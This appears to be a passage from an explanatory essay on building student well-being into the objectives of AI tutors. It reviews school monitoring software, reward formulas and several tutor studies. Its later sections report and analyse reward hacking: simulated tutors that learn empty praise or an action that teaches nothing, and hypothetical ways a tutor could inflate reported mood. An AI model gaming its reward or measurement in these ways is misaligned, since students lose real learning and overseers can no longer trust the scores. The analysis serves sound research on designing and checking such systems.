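In August 2025 the Associated Press reported, using figures it obtained from Lawrence, Kansas, that Gaggle had sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. One former student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

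Those figures come from one district and one product. They also don't show how many at-risk students the software missed, because nobody has a list of them. Many false alarms are almost inevitable when the danger is rare, as with the WHO-5, and a district might reasonably accept two wasted conversations for every useful one. That ratio is harder to accept when the response is a police visit. The Associated Press also reported that in Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of those students may have needed urgent care, but the total doesn't show how many.

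The benefits can be very large for one family. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that police had woken a mother in Neosho, Missouri, at night because software had flagged her daughter's message about a planned overdose. The girl had already taken pills, and she reached the hospital in time. The article also described police waking another family over a poem their daughter had written years earlier.

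Companies publish estimates of how many lives their alerts have saved, but these depend on guessing what would have happened without the alerts. Ayer and colleagues (2023), in a report for the research organisation RAND, interviewed school staff and others about the software. Some staff said that alerts had identified students they wouldn't otherwise have known were at risk. The researchers found very little evidence on how accurate the software is or whether it reduces suicide. A trial could compare schools with and without it, but suicide is so rare that the trial would need an enormous number of students or a more common outcome, such as referrals to counselling.

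Monitoring can also change what students write. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, 58% of students at schools with monitoring agreed that they don't share their true thoughts or ideas because of it, and 80% said they were more careful about what they search for online. These answers are self-reported, and greater care is sometimes good, but a student who avoids searching for "how to stop feeling hopeless" on her school laptop may miss a chance to find help. The software also becomes less informative as students learn to write elsewhere, so a district that saw alerts fall by half couldn't tell whether its students were safer or just more cautious.

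Alerts triggered by what students write are a bad measure of general well-being because they count rare emergencies and miss the much larger number of students who are lonely, tired or bored but never write anything alarming.

### Analytics with students' consent

Well-being analytics can instead begin with what students choose to report. El Aadmi-Laamech, Santos and Hernández-Leo, in *The Integration of Student Well-being Following a HCLA Approach*, describe the Well-being Journey, a tool they are developing at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, mainly for first-year students. Teachers choose a questionnaire from a library based on self-determination theory, so students answer questions about autonomy, competence and relatedness. The tool shows how results change over time, for individuals and for the class, and gives recommendations that a panel of experts has reviewed.

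Students who tried early designs asked to add their own recommendations, because advice from other students would be easier to relate to. The designers plan to check each suggestion for offensive language and for whether it helps students manage their own learning. They are considering using generative AI for some of this work, with teachers and experienced students overseeing it.

This is early design work. El Aadmi-Laamech and colleagues report positive results for user experience but no evidence that the tool improves well-being. They call for ethical care at every stage, from collecting data to making recommendations, but don't explain how students would give or withdraw consent. If a teacher chooses the questionnaire and asks the whole class to fill it in, a student may not feel free to refuse.

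D'Mello's advice on automatic measures of engagement would be a good starting point for consent. He recommends that students and their caregivers opt in, and that schools neither measure continually nor use the results to evaluate students or teachers. For a tool like the Well-being Journey, this could mean that students see their own answers, teachers see only averages for groups large enough to hide individuals, and a counsellor sees a student's answers only if the student chooses to share them. Declining would not affect a student's lessons or grades.

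Consent makes one of the earlier problems worse, though. If only 60 of 100 students opt in, and the unhappiest stay out, the average will overstate the class's well-being. To check for this, a university could compare the attendance or marks of students who opt in with those of the rest, and occasionally survey everyone anonymously. It shouldn't make participation compulsory, because students who answer under pressure may give whatever number seems safest.

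The students also suggested that well-being reports for each course would help them choose what to study. These reports would be useful to a first-year student deciding between two statistics courses. But they would also attach consequences to the scores again, giving lecturers a reason to want high scores and students a reason to give them to lecturers they like.

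## Writing well-being into an objective

Suppose Tally's makers choose a modest measure of well-being, such as a weekly check-in that students answer willingly. They still have to decide how it should affect what Tally does. They could add it to the reward, use it to set a limit, or use it only to judge finished versions. Researchers have rarely tried any of these with real students, because most tutors trained on a reward have been rewarded for learning or speed.

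### What published tutors have been rewarded for

By the end of 2018, researchers had published about 40 controlled experiments on tutors that used student data to decide what to teach next. Nearly all the tutors aimed to make students learn more or faster. Of the two exceptions, one minimised the time students spent on each problem, and the other maximised the number of levels they completed in an educational game. Georgila, Core and colleagues (2019), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Optimize the Policies of an Intelligent Tutoring System*, point out that nobody tested whether the time-saving tutor led to shallower learning. More than half of the experiments found that a trained tutor beat every alternative tested, but the alternatives were often weak, such as choosing exercises at random.

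Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, rewarded a scheduler for learning and charged it for the student's time. Their short course in linear algebra had 12 activities, with the same six-question test before and after. Leaving out the discount factor γ, the total reward for a student who finishes the course is

$$R = 1+\sum_{p=1}^{6}\max(0,\;o_p-e_p)\;-\;0.2\,H$$

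Here *e* and *o* are 1 if the student answers question *p* correctly before and after the course, and 0 otherwise, and *H* is the number of activities assigned. An activity is therefore worth assigning only if it is expected to add at least a fifth of a correct answer. The formula ignores any question that a student gets right before the course and wrong after it. Bassen and colleagues wanted to disregard lucky guesses and slips, but a scheduler that confused students about something they already knew would not be penalized.

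Researchers randomly assigned the 1,987 Amazon employees who enrolled in the trial to the scheduler, a fixed sequence of all 12 activities, or free choice. Among those who finished, the scheduler's students gained more than those who followed the fixed sequence and about as much as those who chose for themselves, while completing fewer activities than either group. The scheduler assigned about ten activities to early students and about four to later ones. Each activity was meant to take five minutes, so later students saved roughly half an hour. Rewarding the scheduler for minutes of use would have discouraged that saving.

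Fewer students dropped out with the scheduler than with free choice, but no fewer than with the fixed sequence. The reward did not include dropout, so this was a side effect. Only 91 and 66 people enrolled in the two comparison groups.

The reward for *IntelliCode*, the programming tutor with five levels of hint, has more terms:

$$R_t = w_m\,\Delta m_t + w_r\,[\text{review succeeds}] - w_h\,h - w_t\max(0,\;t_{\text{solve}}-\mu_t)$$

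The first two terms add points for a rise in estimated mastery and for remembering old material. The other two subtract points for each hint and for time beyond what the problem should take. The designers also mention adjustments for topic coverage and engagement, but no term for how the student feels. The hint penalty discourages dependence on the tutor. But Tally would lose points when Amira stopped to draw her bar of sixths, or when a stuck student sensibly asked for help.

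The formula seems to describe what IntelliCode's designers want more than how the tutor chooses exercises. The tutor uses a fixed mix of 40% reviews, 50% topics the student has partly mastered and 10% harder challenges. The designers tested it on ten simulated learning trajectories, so they have no evidence yet of how real students respond to it.

### Four ways to combine learning and well-being

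Let *L*(π) be the average learning that a policy π produces, and *W*(π) the average of whatever well-being measure the company trusts. In the invented example below, *W* is only mood, which keeps the arithmetic simple but is a long way from well-being. Tally has two possible actions at each step:

| Action | Learning | Mood |
|---|---|---|
| Set a challenge | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Praise the student | 0 | 0.9 |

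The most familiar design is a weighted sum, in which Tally maximises

$$w\,L(\pi)+(1-w)\,W(\pi)$$

A challenge scores 0.3 + 0.3*w* and praise scores 0.9 − 0.9*w*, where *w* is the weight on learning, so they tie when *w* is 0.5. Tally only sets challenges when the weight is higher and only praises when it is lower, so moving it from 0.49 to 0.51 would switch every student from constant praise to constant challenges. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of the two scores 0.45, so the formula doesn't rank a sensible one above the rest.

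The jump is abrupt because the example assumes that every compliment improves mood equally. Suppose instead that praise helps most when it is rare, and that average mood is 0.3 + 1.2*q* − 0.6*q*², where *q* is the share of Tally's actions that are praise. A weight of 0.6 on learning then produces one praise for every three challenges. Weighted sums can therefore produce a reasonable balance, but engineers can't predict what a weight will do until they know the shape of the trade-off.

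The right weight also depends on the units. If the company recorded mood from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a learning weight of 0.6 in the original example would produce only praise.

A floor avoids choosing a weight. Tally maximises learning subject to a minimum level of well-being, *b*:

$$\max_{\pi}\;L(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad W(\pi)\ge b$$

When the share of challenges is *p*, average mood is 0.9 − 0.6*p*, so a mood floor of 0.45 limits *p* to at most 0.75. Tally therefore sets three challenges for each time it gives praise, and average learning is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Olukola and Rahimi's tutor also maximises one quantity within limits, but it maximises engagement and uses the limits to protect learning.

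Teachers and parents can discuss a floor more easily than a weight because they can picture what it refers to. The trade-off is also easy to see, since raising the floor by 0.01 in this example reduces learning by 0.01. During training, engineers often enforce a floor with a penalty that grows while mood is too low and shrinks once mood recovers.

A floor on the average can still leave students miserable. Tally could constantly challenge three out of every four students, leaving them at a mood of 0.3, and only praise the fourth. The average would be exactly 0.45. Applying the floor to each student would prevent this, but a few check-ins from one child are too noisy for the floor to be enforced precisely. A compromise is to apply it to groups that might fare worse than average, such as students who are behind.

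A floor also gives Tally no credit for improving mood any further, even when that would cost nothing. A strict order of priorities deals with this. Tally first finds the most learning it can produce, then picks the policy with the best well-being among those that come within a tolerance ε of it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;W(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\pi)\ge \max_{\pi'}L(\pi')-\varepsilon$$

With no tolerance, this version of Tally always sets challenges, because any praise reduces learning. Suppose engineers add a gentler challenge, with the first step already worked out, that yields learning of 0.58 and mood of 0.5. A strict order would reject it because it yields 0.02 less learning. With a tolerance of 0.05, Tally would choose it almost every time. This is close to Brighouse and colleagues' rule for choosing between equally effective ways of teaching.

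Ranking well-being strictly above learning would produce constant praise, which few people want from a maths tutor. A strict ranking makes more sense for preventing serious harms. A company could require that Tally never humiliates a student, whatever the gain in learning, and then maximise learning among the policies that meet that requirement.

The last design keeps well-being out of training altogether. Engineers train Tally for learning, then compare the new version with the old one in a randomised trial and release it only if

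$$(\hat W_{\text{new}}-\hat W_{\text{old}})-1.96\,\text{SE}>-m$$

SE is the standard error of the estimated difference, and *m* is the largest fall in well-being the company will accept. The rule blocks the release unless the trial shows that a larger fall is unlikely.

If *m* is set at 0.1 in the life-satisfaction trial described earlier, and 6,280 students use each version, the company can release the new version as long as the measured fall is less than about 0.03. With 500 students on each version, it would have to measure a rise of about 0.15 to rule out a fall of 0.1.

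A company might prefer the opposite rule, releasing every version unless the survey clearly shows harm. With 500 students per version, that rule would detect a real fall of 0.1 only about one time in eight. Both rules use the same survey and error formula, so most of the protection comes from requiring evidence against harm before release.

Blocking releases suits slow measures, because the company needs only one survey per version rather than a score for every hint. The company can also keep a small random group of students on the old version for a year, and reverse the change if students on the new version fare worse. But blocking can't find a better tutor. If the old Tally had an average mood of 0.45, the challenge-only version would fail with 0.3, and someone would still have to think of mixing in some praise. A company that submits version after version until one passes is also selecting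 for the survey score, though more slowly.

These designs can work together. For example, Tally could have a ban on messages at night, a floor on mood during training, and a survey of life satisfaction before each release.

### A robot rewarded for children's expressions

Few trials have put a student's feelings directly into the reward. Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016) did so in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, using Tega, a furry robot the size of a teddy bear. Over two months, children aged three to five in three preschool classrooms near Boston played a Spanish vocabulary game on a tablet with Tega beside them as a teammate.

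A phone watched each child's face, and commercial software estimated two quantities. Valence (*v*) is how pleasant the child's feeling seems, from −100 to 100. Engagement (*e*) runs from 0 to 100 and is the software's guess from the face, so it is narrower than student engagement. The reward was

$$r=0.4\cdot\frac{v+100}{2}+0.6\,e$$

The fraction puts valence on the same 0-to-100 scale as engagement, so ten more points of raw valence add 2 to the reward, while ten more points of engagement add 6. The formula doesn't include the child's Spanish, although Tega did take into account whether the child's last answer was right.

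After each task, Tega could react in one of six ways, from excitement to a yawn, or not react at all. For one group of children, it learned from the reward which reaction to use with each child. For the other group, it kept its starting policy of mirroring the child's mood and tending to react negatively when the child made a mistake or stopped playing.

The study began with 34 children, of whom 27 completed at least three sessions. Nine of these were still learning English and did not follow the robot's spoken directions, so the two policies were compared on only nine children each. Between the first and last sessions, average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the other. A difference this large would be unlikely to occur by chance (p = 0.025).

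The rise of 7 has a standard error of 6, so the true change could easily be zero, and most of the difference comes from the fall in the comparison group. Those children had a robot that tended to react gloomily to mistakes, and Gordon and colleagues found that Tega's sad display sharply lowered children's valence. A robot that always stayed cheerful might have done as well as the one that learned. The two groups also differed significantly only in how much their valence changed, not in their valence during the first or last session.

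Engagement had the larger weight, but Tega could barely influence it. The yawn was the only gesture that clearly changed engagement, lowering it while raising valence. Gordon and colleagues chose to compare the groups on valence after seeing this, which makes the result less convincing than a planned comparison. The children learned some Spanish words, mostly the ones the game repeated most often, but Gordon and colleagues don't report whether either group learned more.

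Tega also never detected a child in a lasting bad mood, so it could not learn what helps such a child. Any tutor that learns from experience could have this problem, because the students who most need a good response may be rare in its data or may have stopped using the tutor. European preschools could not use Tega's reward, because of the ban on inferring pupils' emotions from their faces.

### A coach rewarded for confidence

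Georgila and colleagues studied adults and used a questionnaire instead of a camera. Their program, designed for future US Army officers, teaches counselling skills through conversations with animated characters. In one scenario, a soldier asks for a transfer, and the user must discover that the real reason is sexual harassment. A coach can offer a hint before the user chooses what to say, or comment afterwards.

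The researchers first let the coach act at random with 93 university students, then trained it on the results. The reward at the end of each scenario added four quantities with equal weights: the gain on a test, the gain in confidence, and the scores on the current and previous scenarios. But the team did not put these on a common scale, so the scenario scores dominated. The maximum was 1 for the test gain, 7 for the confidence gain, and 20 for each scenario score. One more point in a scenario, which a user earned with one good choice, counted as much as going from zero to full marks on the test. The team had tried other weights, but these produced a coach that did nothing or training that never settled.

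A second group of 72 students used either the trained coach or the original one, which followed hand-written rules:

| Average result | Trained coach | Original coach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the coach | 43.2 | 5.2 | below 0.001 |
| Gain in confidence (7-point scale) | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| Gain on the test (0 to 1) | 0.072 | 0.050 | 0.30 |

Scenario scores did not differ significantly either, even though they dominated the reward. Confidence was the only rewarded quantity that clearly improved relative to the original coach. With 72 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in learning.

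The added confidence may make these students more likely to act, since Georgila and colleagues argue that people often know how to intervene against harassment but lack the confidence to do it. It may also mean that the students overrate themselves. Test scores rose across the two groups combined. The trained coach's students gained much more confidence than the others, but their scores did not clearly rise more. The trained coach sometimes praised correct answers, which the original never did, and it sent eight times as many messages. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also didn't include a coach that always gave hints and comments, which would have shown whether training was needed.

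Gordon and colleagues rewarded expressions over a few seconds, and Georgila and colleagues rewarded confidence in one skill. Both targets are far narrower than well-being as a whole. The two experiments suggest that a trained tutor can shift a feeling that its designers reward, at least in small groups, but they don't show whether students are better off for it.

### Predicting well-being that comes later

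The effects that matter most may take a year to appear, and no company wants to wait that long to choose between two versions of Tally. A company can instead predict later well-being by combining early signs into what economists call a surrogate index.

The company starts with past students whose early signs *S* it knows, such as sleep, absences and dread of lessons after six weeks, along with their life satisfaction *Y* a year later. From these records it estimates the average later satisfaction for each combination of signs, *h*(*s*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*]. It then runs a six-week trial, applies *h* to every student's signs, and compares the averages:

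$$\hat\tau=\overline{h(S)}_{\text{new}}-\overline{h(S)}_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose that in past records, each extra good night's sleep per week is associated with life satisfaction 0.3 points higher a year later. The new Tally ends evening sessions earlier, and its students gain half a good night per week. The index then predicts a 0.15-point gain in life satisfaction.

The method assumes that the early signs capture every way the software affects later well-being. If the new version of Tally also replaces group work with solo practice, students may lose friends, and friendship isn't among the signs. If that lowers their well-being by 0.2 points, the predicted gain of 0.15 is really a loss of 0.05, and the company will release a harmful version because its index improved.

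The link in the old records must also hold for the change that the company is making. Calm homes may make children both sleep well and feel happy, in which case an extra hour of sleep would improve their happiness less than the records suggest. The behaviour index in Jackson's study of North Carolina teachers is a more encouraging early sign, since teachers who improved it in ninth grade also raised graduation rates years later. But that link might not hold for software that raises attendance by sending reminders.

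Adding more signs reduces the risk of missing something important, but the only real check is to follow some of the randomly assigned students for the full year and compare their answers with the prediction.

### Adjustable language-model tutors

Tutors built on language models have made it easier to put several aims into a reward, because a second model can read a whole conversation and grade it. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used this to train a small tutor that doesn't just hand over answers. Their reward for a complete conversation is

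$$r=r_{\text{sol}}+(r_{\text{ped}}-1)\,\lambda$$

The first term is the share of attempts in which the student solves the problem after the conversation. The second, *r*ₚₑ𝒹, is 1 if every grader accepts the tutor's teaching and 0 otherwise. The graders check whether the tutor leaked the answer and whether it was helpful, which includes an encouraging tone. Rejected conversations lose λ points, so a larger λ gives more weight to teaching well relative to getting problems solved.

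With λ at 0.5, a tutor that gives the answer away and gets a perfect solve rate earns 0.5, while an acceptable conversation after which the student succeeds 40% of the time earns 0.4. Once λ exceeds 1, any accepted conversation earns more than any rejected one, so the weighted sum acts like a strict order of priorities, with acceptability ahead of student success. The team also tested a "hard" version in which every rejected conversation earns −λ, however well the student does afterwards.

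| Setting | Rise in solve rate, in percentage points | Conversations that leaked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Hard version, λ = 1 | 12.6 | 5.3% |

The first increase in the setting is worthwhile because it cuts leaks by almost three-quarters and lowers solving by about 5 points. Further increases are less reliable. Raising the setting from 0.75 to 1 produced more leaks, so a designer would have to test each value instead of assuming that a higher one reduces leaks.

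Another language model simulated all the students in this experiment. It attempted the same problem with access to the conversation, so the solve rate doesn't measure what a child could do unaided a week later. The check on tone is also the only part of the formula that relates to how a student feels. A designer could add a grader for distress in the same way, but nobody knows how well its ratings would match real students' feelings.

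Newer tutors come closer to including students' feelings in their objectives. *PEARL* (2026) has a grader that scores conversations on eight aspects of teaching, including emotional support and whether the tutor overloads the student. These scores describe what the tutor did, which is easier to judge from a transcript than the effect on the student. A tutor could score well for warm, supportive sentences that irritate the student.

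*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) calls learning gain the right reward for a tutor but insufficient on its own, because it gives the tutor no incentive to encourage students or build rapport. The paper calls the result an "affect gap" and suggests training with several objectives. It also acknowledges that its simulated student doesn't have feelings like those of human learners, so adding a term for feelings to the reward would require a different student.

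*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025) describes a simulated student with running scores for frustration, engagement, mental load and boredom. Frustration rises when a question is too far beyond what the student has mastered, and boredom rises when the material is already familiar. The student can also interrupt or object. These rules are plausible, but a tutor trained on them learns only to do well by those rules, and they don't cover a student's worry about losing a streak or a child's fear of looking stupid in front of a friend.

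The choice of simulated student can affect the tutor. In a small chess experiment, *StudentSim* (2026) compared a tutor rewarded by a simulator trained to behave like real students with one rewarded by GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model told to play a student. Competitive players who did not know which tutor was which preferred the advice of the tutor rewarded by the trained simulator. Simulated chess moves are easy to check against real games, but a simulator of boredom would need records of how bored real students were.

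Even with better information about students, designers still have to decide what to reward. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model extracted signals from students' work that made it noticeably easier to predict how fast they learn. In simulation, these signals raised the tutor's average reward only from 0.935 to 0.942. A similar system could detect frustration more accurately and still do nothing about it if relieving frustration earned no reward.

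Researchers also know little about how these tutors affect real students' feelings. *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student-AI Tutor Dialogues* (2025) describes large-scale evidence as scarce, because most studies still track only cognitive measures. It uses three language models to estimate the emotion in each turn of a conversation, then combines their answers. Agreement among the models makes a label more consistent, but all three could misread a contented teenager's terse reply.

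### A coach intended for well-being

GROW, a chatbot for university students, has well-being as its stated purpose. In *GROW*, Shah, Lalwani and Salam (2026) wrote instructions for an existing language model instead of training it on a reward. Its instructions were to help students work out what they value, turn this into specific goals and check on their progress. For example, a student who wants less stress might decide to play the guitar for ten minutes a day. The system can put reminders in the student's calendar, and it directs students in distress to professional help.

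Letting students choose their own goals avoids some of the trouble with weights, since a student who cares most about friends can work on friendships. The system can also act without anyone first converting well-being into a number. But the designers still need a number, or at least careful interviews, to find out whether the instructions work and whether a revised version is better.

Shah and colleagues tested GROW for a week with 30 undergraduates, after excluding anyone with more serious symptoms of depression. The students completed a questionnaire on positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment at the start, on day four and at the end. Five others left before the final survey. Scores fell by about 0.15 points in the first half of the week and rose by about 0.45 in the second, and roughly 70% of students finished higher than they began. The study had no comparison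 group, and several students mentioned midterm exams, so the end of an exam could explain a rise of that size.

Students liked it when GROW remembered their exams and asked about them. One student complained that it always agreed and wished it would ask more questions. Rewarding a coach for students' ratings would do little to fix the constant agreement if most people enjoy it.

GROW is a well-being product, but its dashboard includes a score for "check-in consistency" that measures platform engagement. The score rises when a student talks to the coach regularly and falls after a gap. The designers intend it as a gentle prompt for reflection. When use became optional after the fourth day, eleven students continued daily, eleven returned less often and eight stopped. Some stopped because they were busy, and others because they felt they had achieved their goals. The score would fall for both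 groups, so Shah and colleagues could distinguish them only by asking the students.

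## What optimisation does to an imperfect measure

GROW only displays its check-in score. If engineers trained the coach to raise that score, training would favour anything that kept students checking in, including goals too vague to finish.

An educational algorithm is reward hacking if its score rises while students get no closer to their goals. This can happen without a software bug or an intention to cheat, because training strengthens whatever scores well, and some actions score well without helping students.

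In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change in a system's behaviour can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. They proved that hardly any proxy is unhackable when a system can choose its actions with any probabilities. The exceptions are trivial, such as a reward that scores all behaviour equally. Almost any reward for Tally could therefore be hacked in principle, so what matters is whether training will lead to hacking and how much harm that would do. Alexander Pan and colleagues (2022) found in several simulated environments that more capable systems often earned more proxy reward but less true reward, sometimes after a sudden change in behaviour.

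### A simulated tutor that learned to praise

*Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) tests SmartTutor, a simulated tutor that teaches 27 Python programming concepts, for reward hacking. SmartTutor is a bandit algorithm, like the one behind Duolingo's reminders, so it learns which action brings the highest immediate reward instead of planning a whole course. It can encourage the student, give a short or detailed explanation, offer a hint, show an example, check what the student knows, or set an exercise or a challenge. Each action is rated from 0 to 1 for how much thinking it requires. Encouragement requires none and teaches nothing, but it raises the simulated student's engagement by up to 0.8, more than any other action.

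Olukola and Rahimi compared four versions. One was rewarded only for engagement and another only for mastery. A mixed version put 50% of the weight on mastery, 30% on engagement and 20% on whether the action suited the student. The constrained version used the same mixed reward, but it could teach a concept only after the student had mastered its prerequisites, and its actions had to average at least 0.4 for mental demand over any ten steps. Each version taught struggling, average and advanced simulated students in 30 sessions of 150 interactions, for a total of 18,000 interactions across the four versions.

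| Version | Actions that were encouragement | Average mental demand | Mastery gain, average student | Severity of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 25.8% | 0.281 | 0.013 | 0.645 |
| Mixed reward | 32.6% | 0.308 | 0.012 | 0.317 |
| Mastery only | 1.9% | 0.393 | 0.018 | 0.105 |
| Mixed reward with rules | 12.2% | 0.433 | 0.017 | 0.102 |

The mixed version is the surprising one, because half of its reward was for mastery and it still gave more empty encouragement than the version rewarded for engagement alone. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that encouragement reliably earned 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, while the gain from teaching was small or uncertain. Their figure leaves out the scales they report elsewhere in the paper, which multiply changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100. They don't work out the full comparison, but it follows from their numbers. For one encouragement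 and one typical gain in mastery of 0.01, the rewards are

$$0.3\times 0.8\times 3=0.72\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5\times 0.01\times 100=0.50$$

A compliment therefore added more to the measure than a typical step in learning did. An exercise could still score higher if it also raised engagement by about a quarter of a point. Encouragement had its biggest advantage with struggling students, who most needed teaching, because they learn more slowly in this simulation. With them, an exercise would have to raise engagement by over a third of a point.

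Georgila and colleagues' counselling coach had the same problem of scale. A designer can catch it before training by multiplying each weight by the size of a typical change in the quantity it weights, as above.

### How much the simulation shows

The severity score needs some care. It multiplies the reward a version earned, as a share of the highest reward any version earned, by a measure of how often it broke three rules:

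$$\text{severity}=\frac{V}{V_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{v_{\text{progress}}^2+v_{\text{demand}}^2+v_{\text{gap}}^2}{3}}$$

Each *v* is a violation rate. The first is the share of ten-step stretches with too little progress, the second is the share with too little mental demand, and the third is the share of steps at which engagement was too far ahead of mastery. The engagement-only version received the highest reward, but its violation rates were 54%, 71% and 68%, so it scored 0.645.

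The constrained version was programmed to follow the demand rule, so it did well on that part of the score. Without that part, the mastery-only version scores about 0.093 and the constrained version about 0.124, which reverses their order. Even on the original score, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.072). So leaving engagement out of the reward worked about as well as adding rules.

The score also seems to measure each version's total reward on that version's own scale. The mastery-only version's total of 47.5 matches its mastery gains multiplied by 100. If the researchers had multiplied by 200 instead, its severity would have doubled to about 0.21, even with the same actions.

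It isn't clear how much the constrained version learned. A tutor that picked among the eight actions at random would give encouragement 12.5% of the time and have an average demand of 0.46, both close to the constrained version's figures. The experiment did not include a random tutor for comparison. When Olukola and Rahimi switched off the prerequisite rule but kept the demand rule, the tutor broke the demand rule in 60.4% of stretches, up from 5.8%. They attribute this to less varied actions, but the demand rule should have prevented it if the program was enforcing it.

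The gap between 25.8% and 32.6% is less reliable than one would expect from a sample of thousands of interactions. It amounts to 306 interactions, or about two full sessions. With the demand rule off, SmartTutor sometimes got stuck on a single action, and in one session it gave encouragement 133 times out of 150. A couple of sessions like that could account for the whole gap.

The simulated students also could not benefit from encouragement. Every session lasted 150 interactions whatever the tutor did, so no student could quit for lack of it. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that real encouragement can keep a struggling student going, and describe their assumption as a worst case. Even under this assumption, the constrained version's advantage in mastery over the engagement-only and mixed versions was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Struggling students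 didn't fully master a single concept with any version.

In the simulation's most convincing result, the tutor that was not rewarded for engagement gave encouragement 1.9% of the time, while the two that were rewarded for engagement and had no rules gave encouragement at least 13 times as often. The simulation did not represent well-being, so it can't show what a tutor would do if its reward included a student's mood. But a mood score would create the same danger if some action reliably raised it without teaching anything.

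### Correct answers without progress

Real platforms might have the same problem. In the companion paper, *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi counted correct answers that brought no gain in mastery, which gave their rates of 26.5% for Junyi Academy and 3.1% for the Chinese maths platform. The paper's summary reports these rates for the full logs, but the counts cover only 340,988 and 199,605 interactions respectively.

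Most of these answers are probably ordinary practice. IEEE DataPort's *Assistment2009* describes records from ASSISTments, an American homework platform that normally counts a skill as mastered after three correct answers in a row. A student who gets all three right reaches mastery only on the third, so this method would count two of her three correct answers (67%) as failures.

Junyi's own records support this. *EduQate* (2024), a paper on choosing what students should study next, notes that Junyi marks a student as proficient using Khan Academy's algorithm, and it counts the attempts a student makes before reaching that point. EduData's *Junyi* summarises an older set of nearly 26 million records from the site, in which students answered 82.8% of problems correctly at the first attempt but reached proficiency on only 4.6%. At least 78% of those records would therefore count as engagement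 without learning. *MC-CPO* uses newer data, and the site may have changed how it awards mastery, but a method that could classify three-quarters of a platform's activity as wasted time isn't a good way to measure it.

The two platforms' rates also can't be compared. Junyi's own system determines when a student has moved up a level, while the researchers calculated mastery on the Chinese platform as a running average of correct answers, so almost every correct answer there counts as progress.

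Some repetition is surely wasteful. In a quarter of the entries in the older Junyi records, the student was on at least their 22nd problem in the same exercise. Some of that is useful review, and some is probably like the hours Nora cheerfully spends on problems she mastered two years ago. Researchers could tell the two apart with a test a few weeks later, but not from the logs. The logs also don't show that any program trained on a reward chose the exercises.

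*MC-CPO* is more useful on when to impose a limit. In its smallest simulation, a tutor can choose an action that earns 1 point of engagement and teaches nothing, or one that earns 0.6 and teaches something. With no limits, the tutor learned to choose the action that taught nothing 99.9% of the time. When the researchers blocked that action only after training, the tutor earned almost nothing, because it had not learned to choose the useful one. A tutor trained with the limit in place earned the full 0.6. Similarly, if Tally has learned in training to flatter students, filtering out the compliments before release could leave a tutor that has learned little else.

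The limits were less reliable in bigger tests. In a simulation with five concepts, they cut the empty action from 93% of choices to 30%, but results varied widely between runs. Olukola and Rahimi report that their method raised mastery gains by 18.3% in a test built from Junyi's data and by 54.0% in one built from the Chinese platform's. The tutor didn't teach real students in either test. It stayed within all three limits in none of the ten runs on Junyi's data and in two of the ten on the Chinese platform's. The unconstrained tutor's results for the Chinese platform match those from an earlier, fully simulated course to almost every reported digit, which suggests that the platform's data had little influence on the test.

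### A tutor that favoured quizzes

A reward can also distort teaching in a milder way. In *PedagoReLearn*, Hallmark (2026) trained a simulated tutor that could teach, quiz or review. The tutor lost 1 point for every step, gained 1 for a correct quiz answer, lost 0.2 for a wrong one and gained 500 when the student had mastered everything. A quiz step with a correct answer therefore left the tutor's score unchanged, while a lesson or a review lowered it by a point.

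The trained tutor brought students to mastery in about 25 or 26 steps, compared with 37 for a fixed cycle of teaching, quizzing and reviewing. Quizzes made up 36.1% of the tutor's actions in one version and 38.6% in another, compared with 33.3% in the fixed cycle, while reviews fell to about 30%.

This drift is small. The trained tutor finished sooner, so its students took 9 or 10 quizzes, compared with about 12 for students in the fixed cycle. Quizzes also help students, since recalling an answer makes it easier to remember. The more serious problem is that the simulated students never forgot anything, so the tutor could not learn that reviews were worth doing. Hallmark attributes the result to what the designers left out rather than to the learning algorithm. A designer who trains Tally on simulated students who never lose sleep should likewise not expect it to protect real students' sleep.

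### How a tutor could raise a well-being score

A well-being score can be hacked in more ways than a test score, because a tutor affects both how a student feels and how she reports it. Researchers have barely begun to train tutors on well-being, so the examples below are hypothetical cases of what training could find, with invented numbers.

Suppose Tally earns a reward for the mood Amira reports at the end of each session. She averages 7 out of 10 when she has just got a problem right and 5 when she has just got one wrong. Her overall average is 6.2 if Tally sets problems she gets right 60% of the time, and 6.9 if she gets them right 95% of the time. She really is happier during the easier sessions, so the measurement is accurate. But she is also learning less, and she may be miserable in a year, when the class reaches algebra.

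Tally could score even higher without improving her mood. If it controls when the question appears, it can learn to ask only after she gets an answer right. The average then rises to 7, even though her sessions are as hard as before. A company can easily prevent this by having a separate program ask at random times.

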